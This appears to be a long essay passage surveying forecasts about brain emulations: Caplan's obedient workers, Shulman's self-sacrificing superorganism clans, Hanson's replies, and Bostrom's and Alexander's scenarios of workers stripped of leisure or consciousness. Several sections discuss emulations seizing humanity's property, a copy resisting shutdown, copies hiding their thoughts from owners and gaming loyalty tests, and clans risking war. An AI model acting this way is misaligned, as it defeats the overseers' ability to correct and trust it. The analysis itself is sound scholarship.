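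The tame foxes also looked different, which led many biologists to conclude that selection for tameness alone produces the whole set of traits seen in domestic animals. About 12 per cent had a white star on the forehead, compared with 0.7 per cent of ordinary farm foxes. The difference in floppy ears was tiny, 0.23 per cent against 0.17 per cent. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that the founders descended from foxes that Canadian farmers had been breeding since the 1880s, and that some of those animals were already tame and spotted. They concluded that the experiment is weak evidence for a general set of domestic traits, but did not dispute that the foxes became tamer.

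The experiment therefore supports Caplan's claim that selection can make a population much less hostile to people, but not his claim that the result would be robot-like. Tame foxes are playful and demand company, and Brian Hare and colleagues found in 2005 that tame kits followed human gestures as well as dog puppies did, and better than ordinary fox kits. Tame foxes are also not especially obedient, because Belyaev selected them for approaching people rather than for following commands.

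Breeding can also push a trait further than copying can. Each generation of foxes combined genes from two parents, so some pups were tamer than any of the founders. Owners of emulations could find the most obedient capable person in the world at once, instead of breeding for 40 years, but they would need training or mind tweaks to make emulations more obedient than that person.

### Obedience, devotion to work and acceptance of hardship

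Caplan's "robot-like" person obeys her owner, loves her work and puts up with a hard life. These qualities need not go together. If they were unrelated, only one person in 1,000 would be in the top tenth on all three, but that would still leave 8 million candidates. Each quality leads to different values and a different danger for biological humans.

Suppose an emulation named Greta does whatever her owner tells her. Her aims depend on his, so a population of her copies would have the values of whoever owned it. She would shut down if he wanted her to, but she would also forge an election result or help him harm anyone he wished. She would obey a thief in the same way if he convinced her that he was her new owner.

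Hugo is devoted to drafting contracts and doesn't much care who they're for. An employer would get excellent work from him without threats, and he wouldn't want to seize anyone's property as long as he had contracts to draft. But he might resist if biological humans decided to close his department or give his hardware to someone else. Selection for output would favour Hugo even if nobody wanted obedient workers.

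Ivy can live on very little and is not troubled when a copy of her ends. Selection for low pay favours these qualities, but we can't infer from them whom she would serve. Monks, polar explorers and revolutionaries all accept hardship. If Ivy thought that biological humans had no right to their wealth, she would be harder to deter than a more ordinary person, because she doesn't mind discomfort or the loss of a copy.

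This matters because Caplan considers emulations with ordinary human motives very dangerous. In his Econlib review, he supposed that each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property. Because emulations would think so fast, about 100 generations might pass in one calendar year:

chance of seizure within a year = 1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

The sum treats every generation's risk as independent and equal. Caplan thinks the risk would rise as emulations developed a separate identity, since they would vastly outnumber owners who no longer contributed any work. Hanson offered only "a reasonable hope" that emulations would treat biological humans as we treat retired people. After the two debated in New York in October 2016, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson put the chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year at 30 per cent. Hanson commented that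 he had meant at most 30 per cent.

Caplan's claim that obedient emulations would be safe applies only to Greta, and only to the danger of revolt. A million copies of her would not rise against their owner unless they were more loyal to one another than to him, but they could make him far more powerful than other biological humans. She would also have to act without orders for most of her life, because she would run a thousand times faster than her owner. If he gave her an instruction on Monday morning and checked the result on Tuesday morning, she might spend nearly three years working out what he had meant.

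## Shulman's forecast: groups of copies willing to die for shared aims

The emulations in Carl Shulman's 2010 forecast are loyal to one another or to a shared cause, whereas Greta, the obedient emulation, takes her aims from her owner. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. He argues that such groups would outcompete emulations who each wanted to go on living, and would make up most of the population in an unregulated market.

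### Why accepting deletion would pay

Suppose an emulated lawyer sleeps and rests for 14 hours a day, works for ten, and averages 70 per cent of her top speed while she works. She does the equivalent of seven hours' work at top speed each day. If her employer used only short-lived copies, each started from a save of her most alert moment and deleted after one task, the same hardware would do 24 hours' worth, about 3.4 times as much. Shulman expects a gain of several times for tasks that take less than about an hour.

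Longer jobs need an extra step. If a case file takes two days to read, one copy reads it and the employer then saves her again. Copies made from that second save can each draft one clause while the file is fresh in their minds.

Shulman thinks training could matter even more, because improvements accumulate. A company could teach a thousand copies of the same lawyer in a thousand different ways, test them all, and use the best as the starting point for the next round. If the results of training had a standard deviation of 2 per cent, the best of the thousand would be about 6.5 per cent better than the average, and ten rounds would nearly double her output:

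1.065¹⁰ ≈ 1.9

This assumes that the tests measure skill rather than luck, and that later rounds help as much as early ones. The company would also have to delete 9,990 trained lawyers. Shulman suggests similar experiments that tweak copies' minds, and he expects most tweaks to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. Some useful tweaks might work only on one person's brain. Other clans could not use them, so a clan whose members put up with the experiments would gain a lasting advantage.

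An owner might try to force all this on unwilling copies, but a copy who wants to live has a reason to escape or hide her thoughts. Willing copies are also easier to trust. A company could test one with staged temptations, inspect her software, and then start any number of copies from the same saved file. Experience might later change their loyalties, so they would agree to be deleted before that could happen. Such copies could also keep agreements among themselves that no court would enforce. For example, a clan could recover its training costs by limiting its own numbers, as Hanson had suggested, without relying on patents or copyright.

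### Who would accept deletion

Shulman describes two kinds of people who might accept deletion. The first kind believes little is lost. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. A copy saved last night has nearly all of that. The second kind considers deletion a real death but accepts it for a cause. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might agree to make way for an emulation who would do more good.

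Shulman supports the first view with a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys the traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 repeat of the survey, which added a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation.

| Question and respondents | The person survives | The person dies |
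|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% |
| Teletransporter, comparable departments, 2020 | 36.0% | 34.3% |
| Teletransporter, all respondents, 2020 | 35.2% | 40.1% |
| Digital emulation, all respondents, 2020 | 27.5% | 54.2% |

The last two rows leave out people who skipped the question, which raises both percentages somewhat. About twice as many philosophers thought that a person would die in becoming an emulation as thought that the person would survive. This matters less than it seems, because companies would need only a few founders. Answers to the two questions were also correlated (0.65), so many volunteers for a destructive scan would probably also believe that a person survives the teletransporter.

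Shulman points out that the teletransporter question concerns only a person's future self. If an employer saves a lawyer at nine, runs a copy until ten and deletes it, nobody will remember that copy's last hour. Whoever carries on from the nine o'clock file is more like the copy's sibling than its future self. Hanson suggested in 1994 that losing an hour may seem no worse than forgetting a party. That comparison is harder to make for a copy who has spent a year learning a trade and falling in love.

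Training could make copies of the same person care more about each other, and even a fairly selfish person might want it. Suppose Kim cares only about her own future selves and plans to split into two copies. If deleting the first copy would leave it one unit worse off and the second three units better off, Kim would see a net gain of two, since she cares about both equally. But the first copy will refuse if it cares only about its own future. Kim would therefore want her copies to care about each other, and could take the training herself before she splits.

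An employer might not notice whether a copy accepts deletion because she believes she survives in her siblings or because she is devoted to a cause, but the two motives would lead to quite different populations. A copy with the first motive may have ordinary, self-interested aims and refuse to risk the whole clan for anything, while a copy willing to die for her country, like a soldier, would risk the clan for it too.

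### Competition between firms and between countries

At near-subsistence pay, a clan needs only a modest advantage to drive out its rivals. Suppose Farah's copies rent a machine for 10 a day and earn 12. A superorganism that gets 30 per cent more work out of each machine earns 15.6, so it can offer 13 a day in rent and still profit. Farah's copies now lose 1 a day and have to give up their machines, even if no one dislikes Farah's wish to live or knows about it.

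A country could ban such practices, but Shulman thinks other countries would then overtake it. If two economies start out the same size, and one doubles every month while the other doubles every two months, the first will be 64 times as large as the second after a year. The slower country might drop its ban to keep up, or the faster one might impose its own way of life by force.

Shulman also expects superorganisms to be more willing to fight. In his example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will completely destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. The threat of retaliation restrains people who care about their own survival, because attacking means a nine-in-ten chance of death. It would hardly restrain a superorganism, which could see the same losses as routine deletions on a large scale because it could build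 new hardware and fill it with copies of the dead. Growing back from a tenth of its size would take about 3.3 doublings, or a little over three months if it doubled every month.

The example depends on a strike that cannot fail. If each strike carried a 10 per cent chance that the enemy would survive and wipe out the superorganism, including its backups, five such strikes would carry about a 41 per cent chance of extinction. Selection would eliminate groups that often took such risks. A third country could also attack while the victor was reduced to a tenth of its strength. Being able to bear the losses is not a reason to start a war, so a superorganism of pacifists would presumably remain at peace.

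### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He began by observing that, in nature and history, the parts of a single brain share values closely, the members of a team or firm less closely, and the members of a nation or species much less. If shared values were easy to achieve and very useful, he reasoned, large groups should have more of them.

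History is a limited guide here because no ruler could fill an army with people who remembered the same childhood. Copying might make it much easier to create groups with shared values. But Hanson expects copies to adapt to their different jobs, and their values may change as they do. He also doubts that a mind stores its values separately, in something like a small file that an engineer could check for changes. In *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader thought this doubt deserved more emphasis because it could undermine Shulman's argument by itself. Another replied that a large group could tolerate a few rebels as long as they were too weak to threaten it. Shulman's proposed tests would also look at how copies behave, which does not require finding their values in the software. The tests would be less reliable if a copy knew what the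 testers wanted to see.

Hanson's main economic point is that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains at less cost. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not feed them, and more efficient farmers replaced less efficient ones without anyone being devoted to a common cause. An emulation could agree, before copying, that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live. Clans would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by other clans, so applying the same rules among their own members would cost little more.

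This is persuasive for a lawyer whose rent has run out, but less so for a copy who agreed at 9:00 to end at 10:00 and regrets it at 9:45. Her employer could still switch her off, but no contract could make her do her best work in those last 15 minutes. Contracts would be even less useful in Shulman's war, since no court could enforce them. Hanson's objection is therefore stronger against Shulman's claims about workplaces than against his claims about armies.

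Hanson accepts that his own version would favour people who peacefully agree to such terms, though he thinks this would take much less selection than producing loyal devotion to a group. Shulman and Hanson therefore both expect a population that minds deletion less than people do now, but they disagree about whether its members would also share a cause.

The Overcoming Bias post also argues that a clan that keeps returning to a single saved mind would innovate less. Suppose one copy of a lawyer spends a year on shipping law and another spends it on divorce. There may be no easy way to merge them into one lawyer who knows both. If the clan resets them to the original, it loses what they learned. If it copies a lawyer who spent six months on each subject, clans with specialists will outperform her in both.

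Hanson argues that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams, so making them even more loyal would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility. But those teams were made up of people with different genes and rival interests, so the best balance between loyalty and agility could be different for a team of copies.

In a note added the same day, Hanson granted that all the workers in some range of tasks would probably be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that their shared values would make it a bit easier for them to coordinate. He saw no reason to expect the same on a much larger scale.

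### When close relatives become superorganisms

In an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), Shulman compared groups of copied programs to the social insects. Biologists know a good deal about when relatives give up their own interests for a group. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, gives the standard condition, Hamilton's rule, for an animal that could either have offspring or help to raise its siblings. Natural selection favours helping when:

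extra siblings raised × relatedness to siblings > offspring given up × relatedness to offspring

A clone is as closely related to another clone's offspring as to its own, with a relatedness of 1 in both cases, so helping spreads whenever it produces more new clones than it prevents. Similarly, a tired emulation might give up her machine to a fresh copy. If the fresh copy will earn twice as much in the next hour, the clan can pay for more new copies, and the clan grows by the same amount whichever of the two they are copied from.

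Clones can go very far in sacrificing themselves for one another. *Specialised placement of morphs within the gall of the social aphid* describes a species of aphid that lives in galls, which are hollow growths on plants. When something makes a hole in the gall, soldier aphids burst their own bodies to release a sticky plaster and embed themselves in it. *The weird eusociality of polyembryonic parasites* (Whyte, 2021) describes wasps whose egg splits into many genetically identical embryos inside a host. Some of these embryos grow into sterile soldiers that attack competitors.

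Yet most clones do not sacrifice themselves for one another. Aphids reproduce by cloning, but Pike, Whitfield and Foster (2007), in *Ecological correlates of sociality in Pemphigus aphids*, note that only about 1 per cent of aphid species have soldiers. They compared three related species. The one with no soldiers lives for about two months in a completely sealed gall, where no predator can reach it, and leaves as soon as the gall opens. The one with the most specialised soldiers stays for five or six months, and its gall is open for part of that time. High relatedness makes sacrifice possible, but sacrifice spreads only where the group has something to defend and enemies can reach it.

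This fits Hanson's argument about property rights. If a reliable legal system protects a clan's hardware and savings, the clan, like the aphids in the sealed gall, has little need for members who will die for it. Pirates, hostile states or a weak legal system would make such members much more valuable. If so, how far superorganisms spread would depend partly on how well governments kept the peace.

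Biology gives less support to Hanson's point about specialists. Liver cells and nerve cells cannot merge either, but an animal does not need them to, because it reproduces from a single cell and grows new specialists each time. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) explain in *Multicellularity in animals* that starting from one cell also restores the genetic unity that mutations have eroded. An emulation clan could similarly keep its founder's file and train shipping lawyers and divorce lawyers from it, though it would have to repeat the training. It could instead save each specialist separately, but then it would have to check each one's loyalty.

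Even small differences can cause conflict. In one slime mould, separate cells gather into a stalk, which dies, and spores, which reproduce. Howe and colleagues report that the cells have an average relatedness of 0.98 in the wild, yet some lineages cheat by becoming spores more often than their share. Two emulations could likewise agree about almost everything, and one could still come to think that her own copy should be spared. Mixing clans would make this worse. *Self and non-self recognition affects clonal reproduction and competition* notes that mixing can hinder the evolution of soldiers in aphids. However, large benefits can partly make up for weaker kinship. In a model of social wasps, *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* found that helpers could evolve even when the queen mated with two or three males, if helping raised the colony's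 growth enough. At the growth rate the researchers observed, helpers could evolve only if she mated once.

The main weakness of the comparison is that people, unlike aphids, do not inherit their behaviour from many generations of clones. Identical twins share all their genes but rarely offer to die for each other. Newly made copies of an ordinary person would probably be similarly reluctant, so the first superorganisms would need to be copied from unusual people or given a lot of training.

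### Uniform and frozen values

Shulman applies his argument to government as well as business. A state could copy one saved official billions of times to staff its army, police and civil service, and replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work. There could be as many officials as other residents. Police officers in the hundredth year would hold the same views as those in the first, because every copy would start from the same saved state. Values would vary very little within such a government, and on average they would match those of the person who was copied.

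A superorganism does not have to be this uniform. A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that shared values are not enough, because copies who all put the individual first will not sacrifice themselves. Each member has to rank the group's needs above its own life, but members who do that could differ about religion, music or almost anything else. Loyalty tests might not reduce that variety, but a group that makes all its members from one file would have little of it to begin with.

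Keeping values frozen conflicts with learning. Suppose a clan updates its saved file once a year so that it can keep useful experience, and each update has a 1 per cent chance of letting through a change in values that the tests miss. Over a century, the chance of at least one such change is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that institutions run by designed AI could store the original system and reload it as a check. A clan of emulations could do the same by running its founder's original file and asking whether she approved of her successors. She might struggle to judge people who had lived through a century of changes she knew nothing about.

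The argument for superorganisms does not depend on their aims. A clan devoted to a church and a clan devoted to animal welfare would get the same benefit from fresh copies and ruthless training. *AGI and lock-in* (2022), which Shulman co-wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel, says that extremely stable institutions could pursue any of a wide variety of values. In the 2010 paper, Shulman says that uniform officials could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian state. The outcome would depend on whose file the government copied, so he wants people to choose and test the first emulations carefully.

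Superorganisms might also be able to end the competition that produced them. Shulman imagines rival states using teams of copies from both sides to police a treaty. These inspectors would send only short, public messages and return regularly to an earlier saved state, so they could not take secrets home. Enough such treaties could lead to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level.

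As long as groups were competing, their aims would have to survive competition too. A group that spent a tenth of its income on cathedrals would fall behind. Shulman also expects competition to push groups into changing their minds in ways that raise output but risk insanity or altered values, since a group that refused might no longer be able to afford its hardware. A group could therefore keep its founder's values unchanged only while it was well ahead of its rivals, or after it had persuaded them to stop competing.

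## Bostrom's and Alexander's forecasts: workers without leisure, play or perhaps consciousness

Shulman's superorganisms would still consist of recognisable people, who share a founder's memories and care about some cause. In his 2004 paper on "freewheeling" evolution, Bostrom asked whether competition might eventually eliminate such people. In one of his two scenarios, emulations hand over more and more of their thinking to outside services until nobody conscious remains. In the other, they stay conscious but do nothing except work.

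Bostrom offers both outcomes as possibilities, not predictions, to weaken what he calls the Panglossian view that evolution will go on producing good things because it has already produced minds, language and science. That record may owe a lot to luck. If life died out on 99.9 per cent of planets before intelligent life evolved, intelligent beings on the rest would still see a history of progress. Even if the progress was not luck, consciousness and enjoyment may have been useful only under conditions that copying and editing minds would change.

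### Emulations that hand over their thinking

Bostrom imagines that engineers learn to isolate modules of an emulated mind, such as the one that does arithmetic, and connect them to modules from other minds. Those that follow a common standard would work with more modules and earn more, and some might specialise in translating between standards. An emulation could then rent a module when she needed one and stop paying to run her own.

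Suppose Farah, the contract lawyer who earns 12 a day and costs 10 to run, spends 0.5 of that 10 on the parts of her brain that handle numbers. A company offers a better arithmetic module for 0.1 a day, which covers the few minutes she needs. If she rents it and switches off those parts of her brain, her surplus rises from 2 to 2.4, and she can pay for new copies a fifth faster. Copies who prefer to do their own arithmetic slowly become a smaller share of the population. She might next rent a language module to phrase her clauses, and then an executive module that manages her affairs according to her goals.

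Farah's goals might survive all this, since the executive module is supposed to serve them. But there may be little left of her except a list of goals, with nobody to enjoy achieving them. Bostrom compares the result to a corporation, which can be complex and pursue its own aims, although we usually assume it feels nothing beyond what its staff feel. In his view, a society made up entirely of such things could be rich and technically brilliant but have nobody in it who feels anything. He thinks a conscious machine matters as much as a conscious animal, so he does not object to the society running on silicon.

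He also says it might not happen, because a language module may work well only with the arithmetic and executive modules it grew up with. The most efficient unit could then be about the size of a human mind. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked a similar question about companies: why do they do some work themselves and buy the rest? Part of the answer is that dealing with outsiders takes time and money. If Farah had to spend an hour explaining to a rented module what her client wanted, she would do better to keep her own. Bostrom still sees no strong reason to expect the most efficient unit to be human-sized, because our brains evolved under limits that software would not have. For example, we can't copy part of a brain or connect it directly to someone else's.

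### Emulations that only work

In the second scenario, each emulation keeps a whole mind but loses the things people do for their own sake, such as joking, dancing, falling in love and playing football. These activities helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Bostrom questions whether they would still help, since the fittest emulation might be one that works without a break at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". He uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for minds that keep both consciousness and such activities.

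Eudaemonic agents could lose this competition by dying out as their rivals acquired everything they owned. They could also survive, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and its wealth shrank towards zero. The music-loving lineage that reinvested 90 per cent of its income lost in this second way, becoming a negligible part of the population even as it kept getting richer.

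Bostrom thinks the second outcome would still be a disaster, because the workers would have used up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. Strict property rights would protect only what the eudaemonic agents already owned. He makes an exception for workers who increase the resources available to eudaemonic agents, as unfeeling robots might. So the eudaemonic agents' shrinking share is a bad sign only if their rivals took resources they would otherwise have had.

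Even a group that kept its property could lose its character unless its members kept their tastes forever or it gained as many converts as it lost. If 1 per cent of the members who still took leisure gave it up in each subjective century, and nobody took it up again, half the group would have given it up after 69 centuries. For emulations running a thousand times faster than we do, that would take about seven calendar years.

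### Whether play and art would survive

One hope is that play and art would last because they advertise hidden qualities. A poem would then work like a peacock's tail, which takes so much energy to grow that peahens can treat it as proof of health. An emulated lawyer might write sonnets to show clients how clever she is.

Bostrom doubts that displays such as poetry would survive among emulations. Much of the display in nature exists to attract mates, whereas emulations would reproduce by copying. Clients would also have easier ways to check a worker's quality. A bank judges a loan applicant by his accounts rather than his expensive watch, and an auditor might be able to inspect an emulation's software directly. The displays that did survive might not be worth keeping. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for status by destroying great quantities of wealth in public, and emulations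 might adopt a similar custom. Hanson agrees that emulations would show off less than we do, because they would be poorer and would know one another better, as a client would know Farah after hiring 10,000 copies of her.

Hanson nevertheless expects play to last. In *Play Will Persist* he points out that birds, turtles, fish and even some invertebrates play, although nearly all animals have lived close to subsistence. Young animals spend an estimated 2 to 15 per cent of their daily calories on play, and it can make them careless. One biologist watched sea lions attack 102 seal pups and kill 26, of which 22 had been playing just beforehand. This would be stronger evidence that play is dangerous if we also knew how many of the survivors had been playing. Hanson infers that play must be useful, because it is so common despite the energy it uses and the risks it brings. It may help animals practise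 skills, discover new ones, build trust and establish rank, and emulations would still need to do all of these.

His sources also contain some evidence against his view. Several groups of animals have lost play or reduced it, and the species that play a lot tend to have enough to eat. Animals stop playing when they are starving or under severe stress. Emulations would not go hungry, but they might be anxious about losing their livelihoods.

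Copying also allows play to be useful but rare. A young seal has to play to get the benefits, whereas an emulation can inherit them from the one it was copied from. Suppose an hour of games makes a lawyer noticeably sharper for the next hour. One emulated lawyer could play for an hour, and then a thousand copies of her could each work for an hour and end. All of them would remember the games, but play would take up only about 0.1 per cent of their combined time. If we care how emulations spend their time, Hanson's argument that play is useful is less reassuring than it first appears.

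Hanson is also less troubled than Bostrom by a world that is mostly work. In *Work, Play Extremes* he says he is more afraid of a world that is mostly play, in which people enjoy their games and drugs so much that they build nothing for the future.

### Whether efficient work would be enjoyable

A life of work need not be miserable. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, warns against imagining how we would feel in an emulation's place. People today are fairly happy, rating themselves at about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 and reporting more good moods than bad ones. But he thinks we can learn little about emulations from such surveys, because an owner could adjust a worker's mood with the software equivalent of a drug. In an unregulated market, the owner would choose whichever mood got the most work done. To predict how emulations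 would feel, we would therefore need to know which moods are most productive, and these may differ from job to job.

There are reasons to think selection would favor a good mood. If evolution made humans moderately happy, perhaps that level of happiness helps a mind like ours to function. Emulations would also be free of injury and illness, and could work on a virtual beach at very little cost. Hanson says in his book that productive people are happier today. Bostrom allows that joyful eagerness could be the best state for most jobs, and that life in an emulation economy could then be close to paradise.

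On the other hand, cheerfulness may have evolved mainly to impress other people. People who seem happy also seem healthy and well liked, so others want to befriend them. If that is why we are happy, we may be more cheerful than is good for our work, and an owner who didn't care whether a worker was popular would make the worker less cheerful. Happy people may also be more inclined to try new ideas, which few employers would want from a proofreader. An anxious proofreader who dreaded mistakes might find more of them. Bostrom's most frightening example is a runner on a steep treadmill who won't get a break until she dies in 49 years.

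Comfortable surroundings would not guarantee that emulations enjoyed them. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, Hanson said that poor emulations would live in what we would consider luxury. Another participant replied that workers who enjoyed the view would lose out to workers who never noticed it. Hanson answered that surroundings could be luxurious without being distracting. That seems right, but an owner would then have no reason to care whether workers noticed their surroundings.

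Emulations who owned themselves would have a little more freedom. If contentment reduced Farah's output by 5 per cent, or 0.6 a day, she could afford that out of her surplus of 2 and might think it well worth the money. But her lineage would then grow 30 per cent more slowly than that of a copy who chose to be anxious.

Bostrom adds that the question might eventually stop applying. Pleasure and pain happen to be what motivates animals, but later minds might have a motivation system with nothing like pleasure or pain, and might not be conscious. He thinks this is most likely for designed AI, but emulations could also become like this if they kept modifying themselves.

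### Alexander's drugged workers

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander took the argument further in *Book Review* (2016), his response to Hanson's *The Age of Em*. The book allows for mind tweaks that resemble psychiatric drugs, but Alexander thinks they would be much more powerful than the drugs he prescribes. A pill reaches the whole body, while a tweak could change one small region of a brain that has no body to harm. Researchers could also try each tweak on thousands of copies of the same person and restore any who went mad.

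Alexander first considers sexuality, which Hanson thinks some emulations might suppress with a tweak that works like castration, though Hanson expects the demand for sex and romance to persist. Alexander points out that a high enough dose of Paxil, an antidepressant, can already suppress sexuality. He expects companies to adopt such tweaks almost as soon as they have emulations.

His next example is stimulants such as Adderall, which help people concentrate but are addictive and can damage their health. An employer who could limit the effect to certain brain regions and reload any worker who became addicted would have little reason not to give everyone a permanent dose. Alexander borrows an emulated contract drafter from a song by Zack Davis, in which the drafter starts wondering about philosophy at work. Instead of deleting him, the company could raise his dose until his mind stopped wandering.

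Alexander worries most about tweaks that control the brain's reward centres, known as wireheading. Emulations who controlled their own could feel wonderful whenever they liked, and would hardly need leisure. Employers who controlled their workers' reward centres could make them want whatever the employers wanted. Alexander considers this worse than slavery, since a slave can at least wish to be free. Hanson's argument that low wages leave little profit in owning slaves does not apply here, because the employer gains from the worker's extra effort and not from withholding her pay. Employers could still reward only what they could measure, though, so a lawyer given a burst of joy for each contract might draft many bad ones.

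All this would make emulations less human than any choice of whom to copy could. Hugo, the lawyer devoted to drafting contracts, was a real person before his scan, so he presumably had parents he loved and songs he liked. Employers would have to accept those attachments along with his devotion if they could only choose among people. If they could also edit him, they might remove the attachments, or they could give his devotion to a more gifted lawyer who hated contracts. The founders' values would then matter less, since a company could keep a founder's talent and change most of the rest.

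The incentive to look for such tweaks would be strong. A reader of Hanson's blog described a tweak that would let an emulation do the same work with 10 per cent less processing power. That would save Farah 1 a day. If she paid the inventors 5 per cent of her wages, or 0.6, she would still be better off, and the inventors could collect the same fee from every worker in the trade. A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion expected volunteers for experiments to be easy to find, because someone who cannot pay for her hardware might accept almost anything short of torture.

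### An economy that serves no one

Alexander then asks what the work would be for. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother wants a car to take her child to football practice. The company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program, and makes more money each time. Eventually it sells batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing, and perhaps spread to other planets, without anyone wanting what it produced.

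Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy, which he bases loosely on the ideas of the philosopher Nick Land. He thinks the world of *The Age of Em* is partway there, because its workers are people who have lost some of their humanity, and each tweak takes them further. He sees almost no interesting difference between fully tweaked emulations and robots, and is not sure what it would mean for such workers to be conscious.

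Many readers objected that somebody has to be the customer. In his follow-up, *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander largely accepted this. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones can sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain of sales ends with a person. Two companies could in principle sustain each other, one turning steel into mining robots and the other using the robots to mine steel. But nobody would have a reason to pay for such a loop, and it could only arise by accident.

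Accidents do happen. Alexander mentions two pricing algorithms that responded to each other until a book about fly genetics cost more than $20 million. He also worries about long chains of suppliers in which each company slightly misjudges what the one before it needs. If each link passed on 99 per cent of the original purpose, a chain of 100 links would pass on:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

This probably exaggerates the danger, because a company whose products are no use to its customers usually hears about it.

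Alexander did not think the future would look like this, since he expected superintelligent AI to arrive first and change everything. But emulations could create a closed loop without any accident. Suppose Hugo's clan owns its hardware and wants only to draft contracts. It spends all its earnings on more machines for more copies of Hugo, who draft contracts for the companies that build the machines. Selection would favour this clan over one that spent a tenth of its income on music. The loop would still serve Hugo's ends, because he likes drafting contracts, unless later tweaks removed his enjoyment of the work but kept him doing it.

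### How far competition could strip a mind

Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) compares Bostrom's scenarios to a 1967 experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's RNA, its genetic material, in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands that copied fastest took over. After 74 generations they had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because in the dish they no longer needed the genes a virus uses to infect cells, such as those for its protein coat. Sotala expects technology to free human minds from their old constraints in the same way, and to leave something no longer human.

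The strands could lose 95 per cent of their length because the dish supplied what the lost parts had provided. A lawyer's job is much more demanding than a strand's, so competition on its own would not reduce her to something so simple. But a market in rented modules would be rather like the dish, since the modules would do whatever an emulation had stopped doing for herself. The comparison therefore suits Bostrom's outsourcing scenario better than his scenario of constant work.

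Hanson replies that engineers could not strip down a mind in this way, at least during the period his book covers. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that emulations would inherit their desires from evolution's "spaghetti code" (a programmer's term for tangled code) and would keep most of them even when they no longer served a purpose. In his book he expects the most deeply rooted features of the mind to last longest, including those that support social life and those we share with most other mammals. He allows that tweaks might quickly improve intelligence, at most doubling IQ, before returns diminished. Reviewing the book, Peter McCluskey found Hanson's reasons somewhat plausible but doubted that they would convince many sceptics.

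This reply is strong against the outsourcing scenario, which requires engineers to cut a mind into parts and join them to parts of other minds. It is weaker against Alexander, whose tweaks are improved versions of existing drugs, which psychiatrists prescribe without fully understanding how they work. Hanson himself expects tweaks to reduce inclinations towards things like art, sex and parenting. An emulation with all her human capacities but very little inclination to use most of them would be close to what Alexander fears.

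Hanson also replies that such a person would be a poor worker. In his answer to Alexander's review, he argues that our habits and brain modules exist because they once helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair them or find new uses for them than to throw them out. Love and sex, for example, help people form relationships, which can be useful at work. He uses Alexander himself as an example, since Alexander had a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and still wrote long, careful essays. Hanson doubts that a drug to make him forget sex and daydream less would have made him more productive, and argues that an emulation economy would want many copies of him more or less as he was.

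That doubt concerns a drug, which affects the whole brain. A company could test thousands of more precise tweaks on copies of Alexander and keep only those that helped.

Hanson's reply also applies less well to short-lived copies. A copy who lives for an hour needs no breaks or office friends, so an employer could leave the long-lived lawyer as she was and give the stimulant only to her short-lived copies, who would do most of the work. Hanson offers no assurance about the more distant future and says it is reasonable to worry about what we might lose.

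### Losing what matters in one step or in many

McCluskey examined the same fear by asking how the loss would happen. He considered two extreme cases and thought the truth probably lay between them.

In the first case, everything we care about depends on a single feature, such as consciousness, and disappears in a single step. If people agreed on what the feature was and could test for it, they would at least know when someone had made a copy without it. Such copies might still spread if they were cheaper to run and a few people did not care. The outlook is worse if nobody can observe the feature, because we would never know it had gone. McCluskey also suspects that some people care about it only in the abstract. He compares them to people who feared that cameras would steal their souls but stopped worrying once cameras became useful.

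In the second case, what we value consists of a million small features. An emulation who gives up one of them to get twice as much of all the others makes an excellent bargain each time. After enough bargains there may be nothing left worth having, although nobody made an obvious mistake. Farah's rented modules are an example. McCluskey considers this case harder to deal with, because people's own interests lead them to accept each bargain. His one small consolation is that the last step would be like the first case, with a single feature left to protect and little to gain by giving it up.

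He worries less about constant work, because he thinks engineers could design minds that enjoy it without losing much that he values. But he warns that even a tiny disadvantage can matter over enough rounds of copying. The smaller the disadvantage, the more rounds it takes. Suppose two groups of emulations start out equal and the economy doubles every month. If a capacity for fun slows one group's growth by 10 per cent, its share falls from half to about 16 per cent in two years. If the capacity slows growth by only 0.1 per cent, the share is still 49.6 per cent after two years, and would take more than 80 years to fall to a third. Hanson expects the whole era to last only a year or two, so pleasures that slow growth this little would easily survive it, though those that slow it much more might not.

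### What we would need to know about the brain

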